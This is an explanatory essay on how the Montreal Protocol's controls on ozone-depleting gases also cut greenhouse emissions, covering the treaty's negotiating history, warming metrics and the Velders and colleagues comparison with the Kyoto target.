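# The Montreal Protocol's climate side effect and what it implies for valuing an AI agreement

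## The ozone treaty, the gases it controls and how their warming is measured

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. It has also avoided more greenhouse gas emissions than the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding targets, was meant to cut. Velders, Andersen and colleagues (2007) reached that result in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* by comparing actual emissions with those they would have expected without the ozone treaty.

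The gases behind the result are ozone-depleting substances (ODSs), industrial chemicals containing chlorine or bromine that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning solvents. When governments restricted CFCs, industry turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone much less, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which hardly damage it at all. Most CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs are strong greenhouse gases.

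### One molecule, two effects

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 per cent of it sits in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up and ends at about 50. Even where ozone is most concentrated, it makes up only a few thousand of every billion molecules of air. But that is enough to block much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops.

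CFCs barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere, which made them attractive as refrigerants, and rain does not wash them out. *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023) describes how they accumulate and how air currents slowly carry them up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there is intense enough to break the molecules apart and release their chlorine. A free chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine is released to react again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine is about 60 times as destructive, atom for atom, though far less of it reaches the stratosphere.

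Much of the chlorine is held in compounds that do not destroy ozone. Over Antarctica, reactions on the surfaces of very cold, high clouds turn those compounds back into reactive chlorine, which causes the deep ozone loss each spring known as the ozone hole. The destruction stops only when the air sinks back into the lower atmosphere and rain removes the chlorine.

The warming effect does not depend on this chemistry. An intact CFC molecule absorbs infrared radiation rising from the Earth's surface and sends part of it back down. It does this from the time it leaks out of a refrigerator until ultraviolet light breaks it up, which takes about a century on average for CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant.

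Ozone depletion and warming have one cause in common. A molecule has to be stable to reach the stratosphere in quantity, and a stable molecule also has a long time to trap heat. The two effects otherwise differ, as the values that Salawitch and colleagues give for individual gases show. Ozone depletion potential is the amount of ozone a kilogram of gas destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Global warming potential, defined more fully below, is the warming a kilogram of gas causes relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

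| Gas | Main use or origin | Lifetime (years) | Ozone depletion potential | Global warming potential (100 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Foams, spray cans | 52 | 1 | 6,410 |
| CFC-12 | Refrigerant, spray cans | 102 | 0.75 | 12,500 |
| Halon-1301 | Fire extinguishers | 72 | 17 | 7,430 |
| Methyl bromide | Pest control; also natural | 0.8 | 0.57 | 2 |
| HCFC-22 | Refrigerant | 12 | 0.038 | 1,910 |
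| HFC-134a | Refrigerant | 14 | 0 | 1,470 |

Methyl bromide seriously damages ozone but contributes little to warming, whereas HFC-134a is a strong greenhouse gas with almost no effect on ozone. If the main ozone destroyers had all resembled methyl bromide, the treaty would have protected the ozone layer just as well but done almost nothing to limit warming. The climate benefit therefore depended on which chemicals the treaty controlled, and nobody could have inferred it from the treaty's purpose.

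### What the treaty requires

In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987. It limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume, and it lowers the limits on a fixed schedule.

The first schedule required only that industrialised countries halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. The treaty became strong because its members kept revising it. At meetings in London, Copenhagen, Vienna, Montreal and Beijing between 1990 and 1999, they added chemicals and brought deadlines forward. Permitted production of CFCs and halons ended worldwide in January 2010, with a few very small exemptions. In 2016, at Kigali in Rwanda, the members extended the controls to HFCs solely to protect the climate.

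Article 5 of the official text, the Ozone Secretariat's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, deals with the special situation of developing countries. In practice they get later deadlines and financial help. Under the HCFC schedule in force when Velders and colleagues wrote, developed countries had until 2030 to phase out HCFCs and developing countries had until 2040; the members agreed a faster timetable later in 2007. The money comes from the Multilateral Fund. In November 2026 the members allotted it $695 million for 2027 to 2029, a little over half of it in new contributions. Article 4 controls trade with countries outside the treaty, which gave governments a commercial reason to join. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

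Nearly all controlled use of ODSs has now ended. At the same November 2026 meeting, Meg Seki, who heads the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, put the share phased out at 99.5 per cent. That figure covers what countries make and use, which is what the treaty governs, and not how much of the gas has left the air. Old refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers still leak ODSs, and countries may still make them as raw material for other chemicals. The gases also last a long time, and a CFC-12 molecule that escaped in 1987 is more likely than not still in the atmosphere. According to *Are Montreal Protocol controls of ozone-depleting substances also helping protect Earth's climate?*, a chapter from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, annual emissions weighted by their power to destroy ozone had fallen by 80 per cent from their peak by 2022, while the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the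 stratosphere had fallen by only about 18 per cent.

### How scientists measure the warming

The literature uses two kinds of measure, one for the gas already in the atmosphere and one for the gas that people release in a given year.

Radiative forcing, a measure of the first kind, is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by a gas or other agent, usually since 1750, in watts per square metre. For an ODS, it is the increase in the gas's concentration multiplied by the amount of infrared that each unit of concentration traps. Halocarbons, the wider group that includes ODSs, HFCs and some related gases, had a forcing of 0.41 watts per square metre in 2019, according to figures in NOAA's *Is depletion of the ozone layer the principal cause of global climate change?* Only carbon dioxide, methane and ozone in the lower atmosphere had a larger forcing. Three CFCs (CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113)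 accounted for two thirds of the halocarbon total.

That figure covers only the heat the gases trap directly. They also destroy ozone, and the loss of ozone probably cools the surface somewhat. The net forcing of ODSs is the direct warming effect minus that cooling.

Effective radiative forcing also counts how air temperatures, water vapour and clouds respond within days to months of a change in the atmosphere, before the surface has had time to warm or cool much. These responses alter the energy balance again. Including them better predicts the eventual change in surface temperature, but makes the forcing harder to estimate precisely, because scientists have to get it from climate models that simulate clouds differently. The field has moved from radiative forcing to effective radiative forcing, so older and newer figures can differ without either being wrong. Velders and colleagues used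 radiative forcing in 2007, while *Confirming the substantial contribution of ozone-depleting halocarbon emissions to global warming* (Friedel, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) takes up a dispute that arose from estimates of effective radiative forcing.

For emissions the usual measure is the global warming potential (GWP). Imagine releasing one kilogram of a gas today and adding up the forcing it causes, year by year, for a century. Do the same for a kilogram of carbon dioxide and divide:

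GWP = ∫₀¹⁰⁰ F_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀¹⁰⁰ F_CO₂(t) dt

Here F(t) is the forcing that remains t years after the release. A gas has a high GWP if it absorbs infrared strongly, stays in the atmosphere for a long time, or both. Multiplying the mass of a gas by its GWP gives its CO2-equivalent (CO2-eq), so gases as different as methane and CFC-12 can be added together. Velders and colleagues used a GWP of about 11,000 for CFC-12, so a tonne of it counted as about 11,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

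A fairly small industry could matter to the climate because its gases have GWPs in the thousands. The world made about 1.17 million tonnes of CFCs in 1987, far less than the billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Weighted by GWP, those CFCs also come to billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The conversion has some weaknesses. GWPs change as measurements improve. CFC-12's has risen from 11,000 to 12,500 since 2007, so the same tonne now counts for about 14 per cent more, and totals from different years are comparable only if they are based on the same table. The 100-year cut-off is a convention, and the choice of period affects how gases compare. More than a third of the CFC-12 released today will still be in the air after 100 years, whereas HFC-134a will have done nearly all its warming, so a shorter period would raise HFC-134a's GWP relative to CFC-12's. The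 standard GWP of an ODS also leaves out the cooling from lost ozone, which analysts have to subtract separately.

The forcing from ODSs also lags their emissions. Emissions peaked in the late 1980s, but by NOAA's estimate forcing kept rising until 2010 and has fallen very slowly since, because it depends on how much gas has accumulated in the atmosphere. A treaty can therefore be very successful at cutting emissions for twenty years before forcing begins to fall.

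### What Kyoto covered

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, and it took effect in 2005. The United Nations (2022) calls it the first international treaty to set legally binding targets for cutting greenhouse gases. The targets bound only the richer of its 192 parties. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a summary by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), lists 37 industrialised countries and the European Union, whose targets averaged a 5 per cent cut from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Countries without a target had produced about 41 per cent of reported emissions in 1994, according to Velders and colleagues. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

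Kyoto applied to carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, HFCs, perfluorocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride, none of which is an ODS. The negotiators chose to limit it to greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol did not already control, which sensibly avoided regulating the same chemical twice. As a result, a country that shut down its CFC plants got no credit towards its Kyoto target, however much warming it had prevented. The Montreal Protocol had no climate target for the closure to count towards. HFCs, whose use was growing because of the ozone treaty, did count against a country under Kyoto.

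### Why the claim needs a world avoided

Anyone can check a Kyoto target against the record, since the baseline is a real year. "Warming avoided" is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, which researchers have to model. They call this modelled history the "world avoided". In it, governments never made the treaty and ODS emissions kept growing.

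NOAA's scenario without the treaty follows actual emissions to 1987 and then assumes they grow by 3 per cent a year. Velders and colleagues used a range of 2 to 3 per cent. With compounding, emissions in 2010 would have been about 1.6 times their 1987 level at the lower rate and nearly double at the higher one. NOAA treats the gap between its scenario and actual emissions as the upper limit of the emissions avoided each year, and the fall from the 1987 peak as the lower limit. Even the lower limit assumes that emissions would at least have stayed at their 1987 level without a treaty.

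There is decent evidence for that assumption. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone. Many North American consumers gave up CFC spray cans, and a few governments banned or discouraged them. This paused growth for a few years, with yearly CFC production falling from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979. Rising use in refrigeration, foams and solvents then made up for the decline, and by 1987 production was well above its earlier level. On the growth rate, Velders and colleagues point out that the remaining uses were mature markets, which tend to grow about as fast as the economy.

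Velders and colleagues also modelled a history without the 1974 warning, in which emissions of the two main CFCs grow by 3 to 7 per cent a year from 1975. The benefit by 2010 is far larger when measured against that history, but scientists, consumers and early regulators share the credit for it with the treaty. 1987 is therefore the right starting point for judging the treaty alone.

It is harder to say how long the growth would have lasted. Velders and colleagues concede that governments might have cut ODSs anyway, as a precaution against climate change. They think the Kyoto negotiators would almost certainly have included most ODSs without an ozone treaty, because their GWPs are so large, though the cuts would have come later and from a higher level. The world avoided is therefore a fair guide to the first couple of decades after 1987 and a much weaker one beyond. In WMO's *Scientific Assessment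 of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the UN-backed scientific panel extends uncontrolled growth of 3 to 3.5 per cent a year to the middle of this century and calls the result "an extreme scenario".

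## What was known about the climate effect when the treaty was signed

Scientists knew that CFCs warm the climate before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, though people often call the treaty's climate benefit unforeseen. A NASA scientist published an estimate of the warming from CFCs in 1975, twelve years before the signing, and the governments that signed the treaty mentioned climate in its preamble. But they based none of the controls on climate, and nobody had worked out how large the climate benefit would be.

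Analysts valuing an agreement before governments sign it can include the side effects that people expect. They can account for unexpected ones only through a general allowance for surprises, and they have to guess even whether that allowance should be positive or negative.

### Unforeseen, unintended, unplanned and uncounted

In the classic paper on side effects, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1936) asked why people who act for a purpose so often get results they did not expect. His answers included ignorance, error, and wanting one result so badly that they give no thought to the others. He also pointed out that unexpected results need not be bad.

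Later writers mostly replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended". In *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences*, Frank de Zwart (2015) objects that treating the two words as synonyms hides effects that people foresee but do not intend. For example, officials who close a road for repairs do not want traffic jams on nearby roads, but they can foresee them.

The ozone case needs two more words besides de Zwart's pair:

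- An effect is unforeseen if nobody expected it at the time of the decision.
- It is unintended if it was no part of anyone's reason for acting.
- It is unplanned if nobody designed any part of the measure to produce it.
- It is uncounted if nobody included its size in the sums used to set the measure.

The climate effect could have been both intended and unplanned. A delegate might have voted for CFC cuts partly in the hope of slowing global warming, even though every control in the treaty dealt only with ozone.

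### Ramanathan's estimate of 1975

Little more than a year after Molina and Rowland's warning about ozone, Ramanathan (1975), in *Greenhouse Effect Due to Chlorofluorocarbons*, calculated how the same build-up of CFCs would affect the Earth's heat balance. CFCs absorb infrared most strongly at wavelengths of about 8 to 13 micrometres, where the rest of the atmosphere lets most of the heat through to space, so a small amount of CFC traps heat that would otherwise escape.

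He first worked out how much each gas would reduce the infrared leaving the Earth if temperatures did not change:

ΔF = −0.307 × C₁₂ − 0.256 × C₁₁

F is the outgoing infrared in watts per square metre, and C₁₂ and C₁₁ are the concentrations of CFC-12 and CFC-11 in parts per billion. When the gases reduce F, the planet warms until it again emits as much energy as it absorbs from the sun. Ramanathan used an earlier empirical formula in which each degree of surface warming increases the outgoing infrared by 1.425 watts per square metre. With 2 parts per billion of each gas, the outgoing infrared falls by 1.13 watts per square metre, and dividing by 1.425 gives a warming of about 0.8°C. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which absorbs more sunlight. This adds about 15 per cent to the warming and brings the total to 0.9°C.

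Both gases then stood at about 0.1 parts per billion. Ramanathan expected them to reach 2 parts per billion by 2000 if releases continued at the same rate. That forecast was far too high. CFC production stayed near or above its 1974 level until 1987, yet CFC-12 has never gone much above 0.5 parts per billion, and CFC-11 has stayed below 0.3. His estimates of the heat trapped by each unit of gas were much more accurate, within about 15 per cent of the figures used today.

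Ramanathan's model left out several feedbacks and all atmospheric circulation, so he offered the figure as a sign of what CFCs might do to the climate, not a firm prediction. He also noted earlier work suggesting that a change of about half a degree could alter rainfall and ice cover in parts of the world.

### What the 1985 ozone assessment added

The 1985 international ozone assessment, the ozone field's reference work, included a chapter on climate by a panel that Ramanathan chaired. In that chapter, *Trace Gas Effects on Climate*, Ramanathan, Callis and colleagues estimated that adding one molecule of CFC-11 or CFC-12 warms the surface as much as adding 10,000 molecules of carbon dioxide. CFCs had contributed almost nothing to warming before 1960. The panel estimated that by the mid-1980s, greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide were together adding at least about as much forcing as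 carbon dioxide.

The panel also considered a scenario of continued growth, in which emissions of the two main CFCs rise by 3 per cent a year into the 2020s. Velders and colleagues later used the same 3 per cent as their upper rate for a world without the treaty. The forecast of uncontrolled emissions and the resulting warming that their calculation needed was therefore in print before the negotiators had agreed on any controls. The calculation also needed a forecast of emissions under a treaty, which was not yet possible because there were no agreed terms to base it on.

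The panel was much less sure about the effect of lost ozone, which could add to the warming from CFCs or cancel part of it, depending on the height at which the ozone disappeared. Its best guess was that CFCs would cause slight extra warming through ozone, because they would increase ozone in the lower atmosphere while destroying it higher up. Scientists now think the loss of ozone has probably cooled the surface. An analyst who used the best available science to value the treaty's climate benefit in 1987 would therefore have failed to subtract this cooling, which is the main deduction from the benefit, and might even have added a little for the expected extra warming.

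This knowledge reached beyond a small circle of specialists. The same panel published a version of its work in a leading journal in the year of the signing, as *Climate-chemical interactions and effects of changing atmospheric trace gases* (Ramanathan, Callis and colleagues, 1987). In June 1986 a US Senate subcommittee held two days of hearings titled *Ozone Depletion, the Greenhouse Effect, and Climate Change*, where James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist who had served on the panel, testified.

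The organisers of the negotiations also had access to information about the link. William Mansfield was deputy head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which ran the talks. When he wrote about the coming treaty in *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Mansfield, 1986), the journal added a footnote referring readers to a piece in the same issue on the links between ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect.

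### How climate came into the preamble

In the preamble to the final text, UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties describe themselves as "Conscious of the potential climatic effects of emissions of these substances". They therefore foresaw that these emissions might affect the climate. This does not show that climate shaped the treaty, because a preamble gives background and imposes no obligations.

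The clause was almost three years old by then, if not older. Canada, Norway, Sweden and the United States referred to climate in UNEP's *Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1984), which they submitted in October of that year, the year before scientists reported the ozone hole. By September 1986, the clause in UNEP's *Fifth Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1986) read "Recognizing also the potential climatic effects of chlorofluorocarbons emissions". That draft's article on control measures was still blank, so the negotiators had wording on climate before they had agreed on any controls.

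According to a footnote in the September draft, parts of the preamble came from a text agreed in January 1985. But when the talks resumed in December 1986, some delegations objected that their countries had never approved that preamble (UNEP, *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, 1986).

The clause reappears unchanged in July in UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), the last full draft before the Montreal conference. Between July and September the negotiators changed "Recognizing also" to "Conscious of" and replaced the reference to CFC emissions with "emissions of these substances", which suited a treaty that now also covered halons.

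Another change, by contrast, removed a reference to climate. Article 6 of the July draft provided for a panel of scientists to review changes in the ozone layer and their possible effects on health, the environment and climate. In the final Article 6, expert panels report to the parties, who then assess the controls on the basis of "scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". This probably mattered little, because "environmental" can cover climate. The July wording also concerned only the climatic effects of changes in the ozone layer, so on a strict reading it left out the heat that CFCs themselves trap.

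In December 1986 government delegates described their aims in terms of ozone, while a joint statement from 79 American and European campaign groups brought up climate change. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that two months later the US delegate referred to the harm from both ozone depletion and climate warming. So at least one major government had climate in mind. Calling the climate effect "unintended" is a little too strong for the United States, but it looks about right for the other governments in the records of the talks.

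The US delegate's speech also shows how much the talks focused on ozone. He warned the group not to rely on methane to offset ozone depletion. Methane slows the destruction of ozone by tying up reactive chlorine, but it is also a strong greenhouse gas. According to the summary record, he gave this warning because methane emissions were uncertain and methane leaves the air much sooner than CFCs do. The record does not mention methane's warming effect, though he may have raised it, since the record is not a full transcript.

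### What the controls counted

Article 3 of the treaty tells each country how to work out the amounts that the limits apply to. For each group of chemicals, the country multiplies the tonnes of each one by its ozone depletion potential and adds up the results:

calculated level = Σ (tonnes of chemical × ozone depletion potential)

An annex lists the ozone-depleting potentials to use. In 1987 CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 each counted as 1, CFC-113 as 0.8 and CFC-115 as 0.6. The halons formed a separate group, in which halon-1301 counted as 10. The treaty first froze the calculated level for CFCs at its 1986 value, then cut it to 80 per cent and finally to 50 per cent of that value. For halons it required only a freeze.

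Suppose, for example, that a country used 100 tonnes each of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986. Its calculated level was 200, and it had to reach 100. It could do so by giving up either gas completely, since the treaty gave them equal weight. But with the GWPs in use today, giving up CFC-11 would reduce the country's CO2-equivalent use by 34 per cent, and giving up CFC-12 would reduce it by 66 per cent. The treaty gave the country no reason to choose CFC-12, even though giving it up would do almost twice as much for the climate.

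The experts chose which chemicals to control in a similar way. At the February 1987 session they had a ranking of chemicals by production multiplied by ozone-depleting weight. CFC-12 accounted for 33.6 per cent of the total, CFC-11 for 31.6 per cent and CFC-113 for 10.1 per cent. Canada proposed that the treaty regulate any chemical whose share rose above 2 per cent of a global limit on emissions. Nobody in these records proposed a test based on warming.

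The negotiators had no standard measure of warming to use. The GWP came into general use only in 1990, with the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But someone who wanted a rough climate weighting in 1987 could have built one from the absorption strengths and lifetimes of the main CFCs, which Ramanathan and colleagues had already worked with.

The climate benefit was therefore unplanned, and the treaty's own calculations did not include it. Individual governments may have included it in their estimates. The US government's cost-benefit study of 1987–88 is the most likely place to find such a figure.

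### When climate became an aim

Velders and colleagues write that the parties first considered increasing the treaty's joint benefit for ozone and climate in 1999. By then, governments had signed the Kyoto Protocol, which covered HFCs, the gases industry was adopting because of the ozone treaty. The parties had a task force report on what this overlap meant for them.

Governments had used climate as an argument much earlier. At the parties' first meeting, in May 1989, they described some ODSs as "powerful greenhouse gases" in the *Helsinki Declaration on the protection of the ozone layer* (1989) and agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 at the latest. The head of UNEP stressed the connection to climate in his speech at the meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Formally, the parties only took note of the declaration, in UNEP's *Decision I/15*. A year later,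 thirteen governments, including Australia, Canada and West Germany, again cited the warming from CFCs when they called for tighter controls in the *Declaration on chlorofluorocarbons* (1990).

The two dates are compatible because they mark different steps. In 1989 and 1990, governments cited warming as an extra reason for cuts they already wanted to make to protect the ozone layer. In 1999 they began to consider what more the treaty could do for the climate, and in 2016, at the Kigali meeting, they agreed on controls solely to protect the climate.

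The word "unintended" fits the original treaty better than the amended one, which was much stronger and produced most of the climate benefit. The full phase-out of CFCs came through amendments that began in London in 1990, after many of the same governments had named global warming as one of their concerns.

### The best case for "unforeseen"

Even people who knew in 1987 that CFCs warm the planet could not have said how much the treaty would help the climate. The treaty as signed required only a fraction of the cuts that followed. Industry had not yet settled on replacements, and some of those could have been strong greenhouse gases too. When the conference adopted the treaty, the Soviet delegate asked the parties to review the effects of alternative chemicals on health and the environment. Governments also had no climate target to compare the benefit with until they agreed the Kyoto Protocol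 in 1997. In 2007, Velders and colleagues published the comparison that made the benefit famous.

By 1989, climate scientists had estimated in a paper that, if CFC production had kept growing as fast as in the early 1970s, CFCs would by then have been adding more forcing each year than carbon dioxide. Readers of that paper knew that restraint on CFCs had made a large difference to the climate. The 2007 study added an estimate of the treaty's own contribution, after deducting the effects of ozone loss and replacement gases, and compared it with the Kyoto Protocol.

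An analyst valuing the treaty in 1987 could therefore have counted the climate effect as a benefit that was probably large but very uncertain in size. Leaving it out would have meant valuing it at zero, which contradicted the science of the time.

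## Emissions avoided, compared with the Kyoto target

Velders and colleagues estimate that by 2010 the Montreal Protocol was keeping about 11 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year out of the atmosphere. The first Kyoto target was a cut of about 2 billion tonnes a year. This comparison is the basis for the well-known claim that the Montreal Protocol did five or six times as much for the climate as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to do.

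The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand, and the estimate of avoided emissions holds up reasonably well. The ratio to the Kyoto target is less certain because it depends on how one measures that target. It is harder still to estimate how much of the reduction the Montreal Protocol caused, since that depends on what governments would have done about ozone-depleting substances without it.

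### Three histories of emissions

Velders and colleagues compared three scenarios. The baseline uses actual ODS emissions up to 2004, estimated mainly from measured atmospheric concentrations, and then assumes that every country complies with the treaty. In the no-treaty scenario, emissions of all ODSs grow by 2 to 3 per cent a year from 1987. In the no-warning scenario, emissions of the two main CFCs grow by 3 to 7 per cent a year from 1975, and those of the other ODSs by 3 per cent a year from 1987. The paper was published in early 2007, so its figures for 2010 are projections.

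| Emissions (billion tonnes CO2-eq a year) | 1975 | 1988 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.2 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| No treaty | 7.2 | 9.6 | 15–18 |
| No 1974 warning | 7.6 | 12–18 | 24–76 |
| Carbon dioxide, for comparison | 17 | 22 | 29–35 |

At their peak in 1988, ODS emissions were a little under half the size of carbon dioxide emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions were much larger by 2010, and without the treaty ODS emissions would still have been about half their size.

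The estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth rates, and Velders and colleagues had several reasons for choosing them. ODS use grew by 3 per cent a year after the spray-can bans of the 1970s, and earlier studies of a world without the treaty had used growth rates of up to 3 per cent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also expected combined demand for CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs in cooling and foams to grow by 2.8 per cent a year between 2002 and 2015. The IPCC figure is the most persuasive, because people kept buying refrigerators and air conditioners whichever gas they contained. Growth could have been faster, given rising demand in developing countries and new products such as self-cooling drinks containers.

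The rates in the no-warning scenario are more speculative. Between 1960 and 1974, production of CFC-11 grew by about 17 per cent a year and production of CFC-12 by 12 per cent, so 7 per cent looks modest for the first few years. But growth of 7 per cent doubles emissions about every decade, and after 35 years they would be nearly four times as high as with 3 per cent growth from the same starting level. Velders and colleagues advise care with the results.

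### The sum for 2010

Subtracting the baseline from the no-treaty scenario gives 13.3 to 16.7 billion tonnes avoided in 2010. Two deductions follow, one for the cooling from lost ozone and one for the HFCs that replaced some of the ODSs:

low end: 13.3 − 2.7 − 0.9 = 9.7

high end: 16.7 − 3.3 − 0.9 = 12.5

Velders and colleagues deducted a flat 20 per cent for ozone loss, based on an estimate that this loss was contributing a forcing of −0.06 watts per square metre in 2000, about a fifth of the direct warming effect of the ODSs. A world without the treaty would have lost far more ozone, but they expected each further tonne of ODS to add less to that loss than earlier tonnes had, and used a fifth as a first approximation.

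The estimate of cooling from ozone loss is the figure in this calculation that needs the most caution. In 2001 the IPCC estimated the cooling at 0.15 watts per square metre, give or take 0.1, which is nearly half of the direct warming. Using 0.15 instead of the newer estimate of 0.06 would cut the net benefit to roughly 6 to 8 billion tonnes, or three to four times the Kyoto target. Velders and colleagues had good grounds for preferring the newer estimate, but researchers still disagree about how large the cooling is.

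The HFC deduction matters much less. It counts all the HFC emissions that the IPCC expected for 2010, and it turned out to be too large. WMO's *Assessment for Decision-Makers* (2014) put HFC emissions at about 0.5 billion tonnes a year and growing. HCFCs need no separate deduction because the baseline already includes them. The replacements offset so little of the benefit mainly because industry did not turn to another fluorocarbon for about 80 per cent of the ODSs it would otherwise have been using. Instead, it switched to unrelated chemicals, redesigned products, changed manufacturing processes, wasted less or did without.

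A refrigerator may use more or less electricity with its new gas, which changes how much carbon dioxide power stations emit. Velders and colleagues left this effect out of their calculation. They assumed it was minimal, since nobody had tied energy-efficiency rules to the control of ODSs.

The official assessments give much the same total. WMO repeats a figure of about 10 billion tonnes for 2010, five times the Kyoto target. But this is not really independent support, because NOAA's chart of these emissions uses the same growth of 2 to 3 per cent and calculates the Kyoto target in the same way.

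### Forcing avoided and years gained

The same steps work for radiative forcing. In the no-treaty scenario, ODSs exert a forcing of 0.60 to 0.65 watts per square metre in 2010, compared with 0.32 in the baseline, so the treaty roughly halved their direct warming effect. Subtracting 0.06 for ozone and 0.02 for HFCs from the difference of 0.28 to 0.33 leaves a net reduction of 0.20 to 0.25 watts per square metre.

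Fahey and Daniel, two of the paper's co-authors, estimate in *Climate Benefits of the Montreal Protocol* (2008) that the avoided forcing equals about 13 per cent of the forcing from carbon dioxide. The share is larger for emissions, where the net saving in 2010 equals about a third of that year's carbon dioxide. The two shares differ because carbon dioxide had been accumulating since the eighteenth century, while the ODSs that the treaty prevented would have had only 23 years to accumulate.

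Velders and colleagues also expressed the benefit as a delay, measured by how long carbon dioxide would take to add the forcing that the treaty avoided. They expected carbon dioxide's forcing to grow by 0.2 watts per square metre between 2003 and 2010, or just under 0.03 a year. At that rate, the net benefit equals 7 to 9 years of growth, and the benefit before deductions equals 10 to 12. Their published range is 7 to 12 years. For the no-warning scenario, they calculated 13 to 18 years at the scenario's lower growth rate and 31 to 45 at its higher one.

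The delay is perhaps the most useful of these measures for assessing the treaty, because it needs no comparison with Kyoto. The world reached any given level of total forcing about a decade later than it would have without the treaty.

### How large the Kyoto target was

By the count of Velders and colleagues, Kyoto required industrialised countries to bring their emissions to 5.8 per cent below the 1990 level, a cut of 0.97 billion tonnes a year. But most of these countries would have emitted more than in 1990 if nobody had tried to stop them, and a treaty deserves credit for preventing a rise as well as for achieving a fall. Velders and colleagues therefore added a projected increase of 6 per cent by 2010, or 1.06 billion tonnes:

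0.97 + 1.06 ≈ 2 billion tonnes a year

The 6 per cent is an average of national projections ranging from a 32 per cent rise in the United States to a 19 per cent fall in Russia. It is also questionable, because UNFCCC's *Key GHG Data*, the 2005 publication that Velders and colleagues cite for their projections, projects that emissions from industrialised countries would rise by 10.6 per cent by 2010, from 18.4 billion tonnes in 1990. That would make the Kyoto cut about 2.9 billion tonnes and reduce the ratio to between three and four. The projection already allowed for climate policies then in place, so the cut would be larger still if measured against a world without any such policies.

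Measured against actual emissions, however, the Kyoto target required almost no reduction from the industrialised countries as a group. According to UNFCCC, their combined emissions were already 5.9 per cent below the 1990 level in 2003, two years before Kyoto took effect. Emissions had fallen by 39.6 per cent in the former communist countries and risen by 9.2 per cent in the rest. Dividing Montreal's avoided emissions by a reduction so close to zero would give an arbitrarily large ratio. UNFCCC itself warned that many of the projections were several years old and would probably need considerable revision.

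### Why the baselines have to match

Emissions cuts under either treaty can be measured from the 1990 level or from a projection of emissions without the treaty. Kyoto's target was a cut of 0.97 billion tonnes from the 1990 level, or about 2 billion from the projection. Under Montreal, ODS emissions fell by about 8 billion tonnes between 1990 and 2010, or 5.6 billion after subtracting 30 per cent for ozone loss and HFCs. Measured from the projection, the net cut was 9.7 to 12.5 billion tonnes.

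| Montreal measured against | Kyoto measured against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| World without the treaty (9.7–12.5) | Projected growth (2.0) | 5 to 6 |
| 1990 level (5.6) | 1990 level (0.97) | about 6 |
| 1990 level (5.6) | Projected growth (2.0) | about 3 |
| World without the treaty (9.7–12.5) | 1990 level (0.97) | 10 to 13 |

The emissions avoided are five or six times the Kyoto target when both are measured against the same baseline, whichever baseline that is. Mixing baselines gives a ratio anywhere from three to thirteen, so a writer could exaggerate or understate the treaty's effect even with correct inputs.

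The agreement between the two matched ratios is encouraging but partly luck, because measuring against a projection instead of the 1990 level happens to double the figure for both treaties. With the UNFCCC's projection for Kyoto, the ratio in the first row would be between three and four, while the second would stay at about six.

Every row also compares the two treaties in a single year, so the ratio partly reflects their different stages of development. By 2010 the Montreal Protocol was 23 years old and its members had tightened it repeatedly, while Kyoto was in the middle of its first commitment period, which governments had meant only as a first step.

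### What Kyoto achieved

The comparison so far has been between the Montreal Protocol's estimated result and Kyoto's target. In *Dual benefits of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Velders (2007) said that the ratio of between five and six assumed "full compliance" with Kyoto. The target that Velders and colleagues used covers the United States, which never joined, and Canada, which later withdrew.

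Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found from the final emissions data that all 36 countries still bound by Kyoto targets had met their commitments. Nine of them had emitted more than their limits and made up the difference with carbon units, which Kyoto let countries buy from each other or earn by paying for projects in developing countries. Together the 36 beat their combined target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year. On the tenth anniversary of Kyoto's entry into force, the United Nations announced that countries with targets had cut emissions by over 20 per cent, against an aim of 5 per cent.

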